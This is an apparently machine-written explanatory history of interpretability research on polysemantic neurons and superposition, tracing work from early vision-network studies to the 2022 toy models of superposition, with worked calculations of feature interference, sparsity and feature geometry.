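# How superposition research formed a theory of features through toy models

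## Polysemantic neurons before 2022: an observation without a theory

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a body of examples. Because nobody writes the steps between input and output by hand, researchers who want to know how a trained network reaches its answers have to work backwards from the weights. This field is called interpretability. One of its central ideas, superposition, is that a network may represent more features (properties of the input, such as "contains a wheel" or "is written in French") than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions.

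Neural networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons, and the easiest way to understand a network would be to learn what each neuron detects. Some neurons, called monosemantic, detect one recognisable thing. Many others, called polysemantic, respond to several things with no evident connection, which makes this approach harder. The idea of superposition grew out of this observation, but reports of polysemantic neurons accumulated for years before anyone had a theory of when they should appear.

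### A layer with two neurons

A layer with two neurons produces two numbers for each input, one per neuron. This pair, for example (3, 4), is the layer's activation vector, and it marks a point in a plane with one axis for each neuron. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in that plane. The dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, measures how far an activation vector reaches along a direction. Along (1, 0), the axis of the first neuron, the vector (3, 4) gives 3, which is that neuron's own activation. Along the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), it gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

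Suppose a two-neuron layer represents feature A along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (0.8, −0.6). The layer's activations are (3, 4) when A is present with strength 5, and (4, −3) when B is present with the same strength. The two directions are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so a reading along A's direction picks up nothing of B. But the first neuron rises to 3 for A and to 4 for B, so anyone who watches only that neuron will report it as polysemantic. It responds to both features only because their directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. The layer has two dimensions for two features, so the features are not crowded.

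A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature, C, must overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose C lies along the first neuron's axis, (1, 0). When C is present with strength 5, the layer holds (5, 0), and the reading along A's direction is 3 although A is absent. This false signal is called interference. How much harm it does depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are active. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, C disturbs the reading of A on about one input in a hundred, and the two are active together on one in ten thousand. Superposition is the representation of more features than dimensions along overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines the term by the feature directions, not the neurons, because a rotation can make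 every neuron polysemantic while the features stay orthogonal.

Many layers pass each neuron's value through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, its effect on a feature depends on how the feature's direction lines up with the neurons' axes. It turns the vector for B, (4, −3), into (4, 0), so the reading along B's direction falls from 5 to 3.2 and the reading along A's direction rises from 0 to 2.4. If the network had placed A and B on the two axes, the ReLU would have left both intact. Without a ReLU or something like it, one could rotate the whole plane and have the next layer's weights undo the rotation, without changing the output. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.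 A privileged basis is a reason to expect features to align with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Vision networks, 2013 to 2017

Researchers usually worked out what a neuron detects by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether this method depended on choosing a neuron. Using a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, they ranked held-out images by how strongly they activated a single neuron, then by the dot product of their activations with a random direction in the same layer. The top images for a random direction looked as much alike as those for a neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole holds the meaning, rather than the individual units.

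The evidence was thin, consisting of a few rows of pictures judged by eye. In the captions, one digit neuron is labeled as an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. A viewer who can use "or" in a label can find a common theme in many sets of images.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured whether individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions. It applied random rotations to AlexNet's learned representation, which should reduce interpretability only if training settles on a special set of axes. It then scored how closely the image regions that activate each unit match the regions that show some concept. Interpretability dropped significantly after rotation, and for most concepts the best single neuron scored higher than the best rotated unit. This is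 compatible with the earlier finding about random directions if inspecting top images is a lenient test that a random direction can pass. Neurons in these networks were at least somewhat special, as expected from the ReLU argument, but an individual neuron could still respond to several unrelated concepts.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) showed how varied the images that activate a single neuron can be. To find every kind of image that activates a neuron, Nguyen and colleagues sorted its most activating images into ten clusters and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Starting from each average, they then altered the pixels to make the neuron as active as possible. In the last layer of an AlexNet variant, where each neuron stands for one class in the training labels, the clusters mostly showed different facets of a single concept,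 so a neuron with several facets could still have one meaning. The "grocery store" neuron, for example, responded to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the shop seen from its car park.

Hidden neurons two layers earlier were harder to interpret. For one of them, the optimisation produced something between a scuba diver and a turtle. Its top images also included whales and sharks, which suggested a neuron for "something underwater", but it fired for bells, human faces and trucks too. Even when the optimisation started from an average of faces or of cars, it ended near a turtle with goggles.

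Nguyen and colleagues offered several explanations and chose none. Their clusters might be impure. The neuron might be a true mixture of concepts, or part of a distributed code, in which meaning lies in the joint pattern of many neurons. Or it might respond to a round outline, vaguely like goggles, that most of these images happen to contain. They applied two techniques for tracing a neuron's activity back to the pixels responsible, and the results were consistent with all of these explanations. The goggles explanation is the hardest to reconcile with the later theory of superposition, because it would mean the neuron has a single meaning that the observer had missed.

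### Features, circuits and a car among the dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from OpenAI, turned observations of this kind into a research programme. It studied InceptionV1, another classifier of photographs, and made three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that features connect through weights to form circuits, small subgraphs of the network that carry out a recognisable computation. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks trained on different tasks.

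Their main example for the claim about features was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Images optimised to activate these neurons contain curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Rotating such a photograph makes the first neuron stop responding and the next one in the family start. The weights that feed the neurons build a curve from shorter tangent pieces, and when the researchers set such weights by hand, the resulting neurons largely reproduced the originals. Seven separate lines of evidence indicated that the neurons detect curves. A more elaborate circuit detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, each of which inhibits the other, and it then merges them into neurons that respond to both.

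The essay contrasted this with neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron was not responding to some subtle property shared by cats and cars. Such neurons make circuits harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

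"Zoom In" added to earlier reports an example in which the mixing was visible in the network's weights. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a car neuron, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the weights instead spread the car feature across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Their reason for it was that it frees neurons for more important tasks, while later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. They also noted that a space of m dimensions holds only m orthogonal directions but exponentially many that are almost orthogonal.

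The case is evidence against one explanation of polysemantic neurons, that the network cannot separate cars from dogs. The network had a clean car neuron, and one layer later it spread the car feature across neurons that also detect dogs, which is why *Zoom In* calls polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate". The essay does not establish why the feature was spread. It does not count the features in that layer, so it could not show that the layer had too few neurons, and one circuit in one network is little evidence of how common the pattern is. Training might also have produced the spread without any benefit to the network, provided it did no harm.

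The essay also relies on two meanings of "feature". Its glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns one number to each input, and adds that in practice features are directions and often single neurons. By that definition 4e:55 is a feature, and the glossary lists it as a "polysemantic feature". But in the account of the car circuit, a feature has to be a property that the network represents, which can be spread over several neurons and still be one feature. An observer can find features in the first sense by listing neurons, but finding them in the second sense requires some independent way to say what they are.

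### Sums of a few directions

Several neighbouring fields already worked with properties represented across many units. Neuroscientists had found or proposed such population codes in many brain regions, especially the motor cortex. Some work on artificial networks had also favoured directions over neurons before *Zoom In*. As *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts, researchers could often use dimensionality reduction, which compresses many coordinates into a few, to find combinations of neurons that encode single features. This supports the idea of feature directions but doesn't show whether there are more of them than there are neurons.

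Sparse coding takes that step. The method is older than the networks discussed here; Shi and colleagues cite work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field from 1996. It treats each observation as approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and searches for the dictionary and the weights together. The two-neuron layer shows why the sum must be limited to a few directions. The vector (5, 0) could be C alone with strength 5. It could also be A with strength 3 plus B with strength 4, since 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5, 0), and infinitely many other mixtures of the three give the same vector. If we know that only one feature is active at a time, C is the only possible answer.

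Compressed sensing provides the mathematics for when the directions are known. It deals with recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a small set of measurements, each a weighted sum over the whole list. Ordinarily, this takes as many measurements as there are entries. But when few entries are non-zero, there are far fewer possible lists to distinguish, and a suitable search can recover the list exactly from a number of measurements roughly proportional to the number of non-zero entries. This makes it plausible that a narrow layer could hold many sparse features, but the network may not be able to use them, because recovery requires a full optimisation, while the network's next layer only takes dot products and applies a simple function to the result.

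The closest thing to superposition in a trained model was found in word embeddings. A word embedding assigns each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings, and is trained so that words found in similar contexts get similar vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors those meanings would have if each were a separate word. The sum for "tie" includes vectors for the clothing, the drawn match and the physical act. They proved that, under a simplified statistical model of how text arises, the weights are the relative frequencies of the senses. If a word has two senses and one accounts for three quarters of its occurrences, that sense gets weight 0.75 and the other 0.25.

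They tested the claim by creating artificial ambiguous words. For each pair of unrelated words, they replaced every occurrence of either word with the same new token, trained a vector for that token, and compared it with the predicted sum. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones) was about 0.9 for the two embedding methods they tried. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace about 90 percent of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

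Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to look for the components that sum to a word vector. They sought a dictionary in which each word's 300-dimensional vector needed at most five entries, and found that about 2,000 entries worked best. Repeated runs from different random starts gave largely the same set, which is some evidence that the directions were in the data. Most entries corresponded to a recognisable topic, with nearest neighbours such as "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor". However, around 100 entries seemed meaningless, and the last one or two that the method assigned to a word were often mistakes. In a test where the method had to pick a word's true senses out of 20 candidates, it achieved 65 percent precision and 75 percent recall with four guesses per word, about the level of non-native speakers of English.

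By 2016 researchers had a learned representation with far more meaningful directions than dimensions, and a working method for finding them. It differs from the car among the dogs because the vector for "tie" is a fixed average over a whole corpus, weighted by how often each sense occurs. An activation vector belongs to one input, and its weights should reflect what is present in that input. The theorem also derives the sums from the statistics of text rather than from a shortage of dimensions, so it would hold even for a word with two senses in a 300-dimensional space. It doesn't predict how many features a layer of a network would hold.

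### Random directions that looked meaningful

Meanwhile, the method behind most of the observations came into question. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, starting with neuron 221, one coordinate of its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people handling objects, such as a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a convincing interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

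They then measured how general the effect was. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80 percent), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82 percent), and 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets (14 percent). Across four text collections, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

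Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect to the shape of the data as well as to errors by annotators. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell most of the collections apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences in a collection that score highest along a random direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but they differ from the top sentences in other collections, even if the network does not use that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished global concepts, which grow more frequent along a direction from any starting point, from dataset-level concepts, whose direction has meaning only for one kind of text, and from local concepts, which form clusters and have no direction.

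A neuron may look monosemantic only because the dataset is narrow. The same illusion, repeated several times, may make a neuron look polysemantic even if the network has not stored several features on it. The finding that neurons and random directions did equally well is weaker than it appears, because the coordinates tested come from BERT's layer output. That output is close to the kind of representation that Elhage and colleagues class as having no privileged basis, so there was less reason to expect neurons to do better there than after a ReLU.

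### An attempt to train clearer neurons

By 2022 polysemantic neurons were blocking work on interpreting transformers, the architecture of modern language models. The difficulty was in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers, where the problem seemed worse than it had been in vision models. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to change the network to make features more likely to align with single neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that goes almost entirely to the largest values in the layer. A vector such as (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through nearly unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1), which spreads a feature over four neurons, shrinks to a quarter of its size.

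SoLU on its own made neurons look much clearer, but it hurt the models' performance as much as shrinking them by 30 to 50 percent would have. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the whole layer to a standard size, restored the performance. Evaluators spent one or two minutes per neuron reading text that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from, and marked it interpretable if one rule covered at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent in models of 1 to 40 layers, and from 33 to 42 percent in the largest model, which had 64 layers. A 16-layer model with the normalisation step and the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU.

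Elhage and colleagues were as interested in the loss of performance and its recovery as in the gain. If a network benefits from spreading features over shared neurons, then penalising the spread should hurt its performance, and it did. The normalisation step lets the network avoid the penalty, because rescaling the layer restores the size of a thinly spread feature that SoLU has shrunk. They came to suspect that their models had kept many features in superposition at small activations, which the evaluators did not examine, and that making some neurons clearer had made other features harder to find. They counted all this as moderate evidence for superposition. In a later note they also grew more pessimistic about the measure itself, since a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. This is related to the problem with BERT, since in both cases a neuron's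 top examples are a poor guide to what else it does.

### Rival explanations without a test

In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* reported that superposition was researchers' default explanation for polysemantic neurons mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, and that "very little is known about why polysemanticity occurs". The paper used "polysemanticity" for what people observe and "superposition" for one hypothesis about its cause. A neuron might look mixed because it tracks a single property that people have no name for. There might be no more features than neurons, but the features might lie at an angle to the neurons, as A and B did in the two-neuron layer. This misalignment could be mere chance. Or, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the network might be representing more features than the layer has neurons.

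These two explanations call for different research. If the basis has merely rotated, researchers should look for a set of axes that gives each feature its own axis, but if features outnumber dimensions, no such set exists. A failed search would not have shown which explanation was right, because the search method might have been inadequate. Settling the question required counting the features in a trained network and comparing their number with m, the number of dimensions, but nobody had a list of those features.

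The packing explanation was also too vague to test. *Zoom In* had tied it to features that do not occur together, and *Softmax Linear Units* added that important features might get their own neurons. Neither paper specified how rare features must be before sharing neurons helps, how many features a layer of m neurons should hold, or which features should get their own neuron. The explanation was consistent with a network full of polysemantic neurons and with one that had hardly any. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. They set out to provide one with networks of a few neurons, trained on data whose features they had chosen.

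## The 2022 toy model: when sparse features share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data from a fixed list of features and trained very small networks to pass the data through fewer dimensions than there were features. They then examined which features the networks preserved and how the directions of those features were arranged.

### What counted as a feature

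Each input is a list of n feature values, x = (x_1, ..., x_n). Each feature is active with probability p. When it is active, its value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and otherwise its value is zero. The features are independent unless an experiment links them. Each feature also has an importance, I_i, which sets how much an error in that feature adds to the network's loss, the quantity that training reduces.

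The data therefore reflect the assumptions that features are rare, that they outnumber neurons, and that some matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues argued for the first by pointing out that most positions in an image contain no dog head and most words of text do not refer to Martin Luther King. For the second, they noted that language models contain information about little-known people, who presumably outnumber the models' neurons.

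In these experiments, a feature is one coordinate of the input. Elhage and colleagues thought of the coordinates as the neurons of an imaginary larger network in which every neuron has a single meaning, and of the small network as a noisy imitation of it. For real networks, they considered three definitions without settling on one. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as a feature, though it looks more like a mixture of two. It could be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude any chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on but no chemist has yet recognised. Or it could be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron.

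"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with the large-network definition of a feature in mind, though it admits that this definition is slightly circular. The definition works for curve detectors, which appear as neurons in many vision models above some minimum size. It helps little with a property that researchers have seen only in polysemantic neurons, because checking would mean training a larger network of unknown size. The paper's results also suggest that very large networks may still keep many of their features in superposition. The paper does not commit to any of the three definitions, and cites a book by Imre Lakatos on how often research has to rethink its definitions.

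They were more exact about how a network might hold its features, and listed four properties, each stricter than the one before:

- A representation is decomposable if one can describe it in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the others.
- It is linear if each feature has a direction, W_i, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.
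- It is free of superposition if WᵀW, the table of dot products between all the directions, is an invertible matrix. A linear map can then recover every feature exactly.
- It is aligned with the neurons if each direction lies along one neuron's axis.

Elhage and colleagues expected the first two properties to be widespread and the last two to hold only sometimes. The matrix test works only for features the network represents, because a feature with no direction also makes the matrix non-invertible.

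### A network that copies its input

The network has to reproduce its input after compressing it. It first computes h = Wx, which turns the n feature values into m activations, with m smaller than n. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The network then computes x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). For each feature, it takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a number b_i called a bias, and applies the ReLU. Using the same directions for writing and reading leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the importance-weighted squared error,

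L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

Elhage and colleagues compared this network with a linear version that lacks the ReLU. Adapting earlier work by Andrew Saxe and others on linear networks, they wrote the linear version's loss, up to a constant and for slightly simpler data, as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second sum is interference, and it grows whenever two directions overlap, whether their dot product is positive or negative. Suppose two features, each of importance 1, must fit in one dimension. Storing one at full length and dropping the other makes the first sum 1 and the second 0. Storing both in opposite directions, each with a squared length of ½, makes each sum ½, so the total is again 1. Sharing the dimension doesn't lower the total, and if one feature is more important, keeping it alone is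 strictly better. This is why the linear network keeps only the m most important features. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method for compressing data, likewise keeps the few directions along which the data vary most.

The ReLU can remove interference from negative overlaps. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the reading of feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j). If the two directions have a negative dot product and the bias is zero, the reading is zero, so the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, but it lowers the readings of active features, so the network has to lengthen its directions to compensate.

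Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. With p = 1, every feature was always active, and the ReLU network, like the linear one, represented only the five most important features. As p fell, it began to represent more. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions. At very low p, every feature was in superposition, with some positive interference that negative biases suppressed. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

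### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows where the benefit comes from and is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two equally important features and a single dimension, so h is one number.

One option is to store the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The network copies the first feature perfectly. For the second, it can only output a constant, and the best constant is the feature's mean, p/2. The expected squared error is then the variance of the feature. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the average square of the feature is p/3. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a cost of

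p/3 − p²/4.

The alternative is to store both as an antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Now h = x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If the first feature is active alone with value 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which are both right. If the features have values 0.7 and 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. Errors therefore occur only when both features are active, which has probability p², and the total squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two such numbers averages 1/6, so the cost is p² × 2 × 1/6, or

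p²/3.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 1, the loss from sharing is four times the loss from dropping a feature. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives a loss of about 0.031, and sharing gives about 0.003. At p = 0.01, the loss from dropping a feature is about a hundred times the loss from sharing. The loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p because it occurs whenever that feature appears, while the loss from sharing shrinks with p² because it occurs only when the two features appear together.

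The advantage depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues point out that when two features share a dimension, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the unexplained share tends to zero as the features become rarer. Based on the losses above, it is already about 5 percent at p = 0.1.

This calculation compares only two solutions, but a trained network can also rescale its weights and adjust its biases. At p = 0.5, lengthening both directions by about 5 percent lowers the loss of the shared solution from 0.083 to 0.081. The two solutions compared here have equal loss at p = 4/7, but a trained network need not switch exactly there.

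### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues extended the two-feature case to features of unequal importance. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They then plotted whether the second feature had no direction, had its own dimension, or shared one with the first. They also computed the loss of the three corresponding solutions, W = [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and plotted which was lowest.

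The two diagrams agreed in outline, and the hand calculation gives their general shape. If the second feature has importance I, dropping it gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. With I = 0.1, sharing has the lower loss only when p is below 0.16. With I = 10, the network would drop the first feature instead, and the limit is again 0.16. Sharing is therefore better over the widest range of p when the features are equally important. If one feature matters much less than the other, the network drops it unless both are quite rare.

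The boundaries in the theoretical diagram are sharp. Each solution's loss changes smoothly with p and I, but where the losses of two solutions cross, the best solution switches and the weights jump. Elhage and colleagues called this a phase change, using the term loosely for any discontinuous change. The boundaries show how rare features must be before sharing helps and which features should get their own dimension, which the superposition hypothesis had not previously specified.

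"Toy Models of Superposition" repeats the exercise with three features in two dimensions, where the network can pair any two of them. The theoretical diagram for that case covers four solutions but omits the one in which all three features share the plane.

The list of solutions for two features was also incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases. He found a further solution in which both features point the same way, each with a weight of about 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of their values for both features. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found it when features are common and both are important.

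In his solution, each output is wrong by half the difference between the two values, so the same arithmetic as before gives a total loss of p/3 − p²/4. This equals the loss from dropping one feature and guessing its mean. But guessing the mean requires a bias, and without one, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, so the confused solution is better. This is an odd case for a theory of features, because the network puts two features on one direction and the output can't distinguish them.

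McGrath also found that not every boundary is sharp. Some of the best solutions change smoothly with sparsity, which accounts for a blurred region in the diagram for trained networks, while the switch between antipodal and confused features appears to be abrupt. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, so training can settle in the worse one. In their reply, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had not realised the confused solution could occur without correlated features.

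### Fractions of a dimension

When there were many equally important features, they shared dimensions in other ways besides antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 dimensions and varied p. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped one has length about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing m by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As features became rarer, this average fell unevenly, staying near 1 and later near ½ over a wide range of p, where the features had formed antipodal pairs.

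*Toy Models of Superposition* also defines a dimensionality for each single feature:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far every direction, including the feature's own, extends along that line, so it measures how many features share the dimension. For a feature in an antipodal pair, D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. For three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, every dot product between two of them is −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Plotted one by one, the features clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction belonged to a shape:

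| Shape formed by the directions | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find the arrangement of electrons on the surface of a sphere that minimises their energy. If the biases are zero and a fixed number of features have directions of length 1, interference is the only remaining loss when one feature is active. Minimising the loss then means spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible, which is a Thomson problem with a somewhat unusual energy function.

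A space of 30 dimensions contains figures of only one, two or three dimensions because larger arrangements can split into small groups in orthogonal subspaces. For example, five points on an ordinary sphere settle into two pyramids joined at a triangular base. This figure consists of a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, so features in the triangle do not interfere with features in the pair. Elhage and colleagues therefore saw features with dimensionality ⅔ and ½, rather than the 3/5 that each would have if the five points formed a single shape. Splitting in this way limits how many features can disturb any one reading at once.

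The dimensionalities tended to add up to m, and Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley explained why in a later comment. Dimensionalities are closely related to leverage scores, which measure how much each row contributes to a matrix in matrix approximation and always add up to the matrix's rank. The two are equal when the directions are spread evenly, meaning that their total extent is the same along every line through the space. The sum therefore follows from this even spread and doesn't depend on any special property of neural networks.

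Elhage and colleagues warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be peculiar to the toy model. The geometry depends on features being nearly identical. To test unequal features, they took five that formed a pentagon in a plane, each active with probability p = 0.05, and changed how often one of them was active. When it was more frequent than the rest, the other directions moved away from it and the pentagon stretched. When it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs. In a comment, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, reported that clean shapes often emerged more readily when more features had to share the space and when training ran longer.

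Even when all features are equally important, the network may not give every feature a direction. *Emergent phases of superposition (2026)* studies the same network with equal importances and distinguishes partial representation, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out, from full representation, where it represents them all.

Elhage and colleagues also used a result from compressed sensing to bound how many features a layer can hold. The limit is lower than the exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions noted in "Zoom In" might suggest. Recovering a list of n numbers, of which k are non-zero, takes a number of measurements at least proportional to k log(n/k). If each of n features is active with probability p, then k is about pn, so the number of dimensions m must grow at least in proportion to n × p × log(1/p).

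For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, however many nearly orthogonal directions exist. Making features rarer raises this limit, almost sevenfold when p falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The bound leaves the constant unspecified, and it applies only if recovery is near-perfect and W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. It does not predict what the toy network will store within that limit.

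### Features that occur together

The experiments so far used independent features, but properties of real inputs are often related. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues created correlated features by using one random draw to turn a whole group on or off, while the values within the group still varied independently. They created anticorrelated features by allowing only one feature in a group to be active at a time.

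When two correlated pairs shared a plane, the network placed the members of each pair at right angles, so that they did not interfere. With three correlated pairs in a plane, this was no longer possible, and the network placed the members of each pair side by side. It placed anticorrelated features in opposite directions, which adds no error if the two are never active together. In a larger network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, the features within each group were nearly orthogonal, and the interference was mainly between the groups. Inputs that activate only one group would therefore show hardly any superposition.

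With even less room, correlated features merge into one. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions and varied p. Below about 0.05, all six features had their own directions and formed a hexagon, with the features in each pair next to each other. Between 0.05 and 0.15, one pair merged into a single direction, and from about 0.15 to 0.2, two pairs did. From 0.25 to 0.5, all three pairs had merged, and above that the solution was close to PCA. For a merged pair a and b, the network represented (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference between them.

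The two-feature calculation shows why. Suppose that a and b are always active together and share one dimension. Placing them in opposite directions now produces an error every time they appear, with an expected loss of p/3. Storing one and guessing the mean of the other gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, as before. Storing their sum and outputting half of it for each gives p/12. At p = 0.1, these losses are about 0.033, 0.031 and 0.008. For independent features at the same p, opposite directions gave a loss of 0.003, by far the lowest of the three, so correlation alone moves opposite directions from best to worst.

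The collapse casts doubt on the idea that each direction in a network stands for one feature. The experimenter's list contains a and b, but the network has a direction only for their sum. Elhage and colleagues had not wanted to count this kind of mixture as a feature when they discussed cats and cars. An observer who did not know how the data arose would find one clean direction and have no reason to suspect that it stood for two properties. Whether a and b are "the features" depends on whether the word refers to the structure of the data or to what the network represents. In the experiments with independent, rare features, the two meanings had mostly coincided.

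The arrangements also developed in steps during training. In a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. When a network represented two correlated groups of three features in three dimensions, the feature directions went through a series of distinct geometric changes, starting from a solution like PCA and often ending in an octahedron. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large networks might consist of many small jumps like these, but they did not test this.

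### Neurons and computation

Polysemantic neurons had prompted the research, but the basic toy network has no privileged basis in its middle layer, so its neurons have no special status. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks for each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss.

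When p was above about 0.5, every neuron in the best network represented a single feature. As features became rarer, polysemantic neurons appeared alongside monosemantic ones, and below p = 0.08 all five were polysemantic. At p = 0.04 and below, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this variant. Copying an input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer, and training bypasses it where possible. If the middle layer has a bias, for example, training makes the bias large enough to keep every neuron positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

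"Toy Models of Superposition" therefore gave the network a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Active features now took values between −1 and 1, and the network computed h = ReLU(W₁x) and y' = ReLU(W₂h + b), with separate weights for each layer. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature that shares no neurons with other features needs two of its own. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

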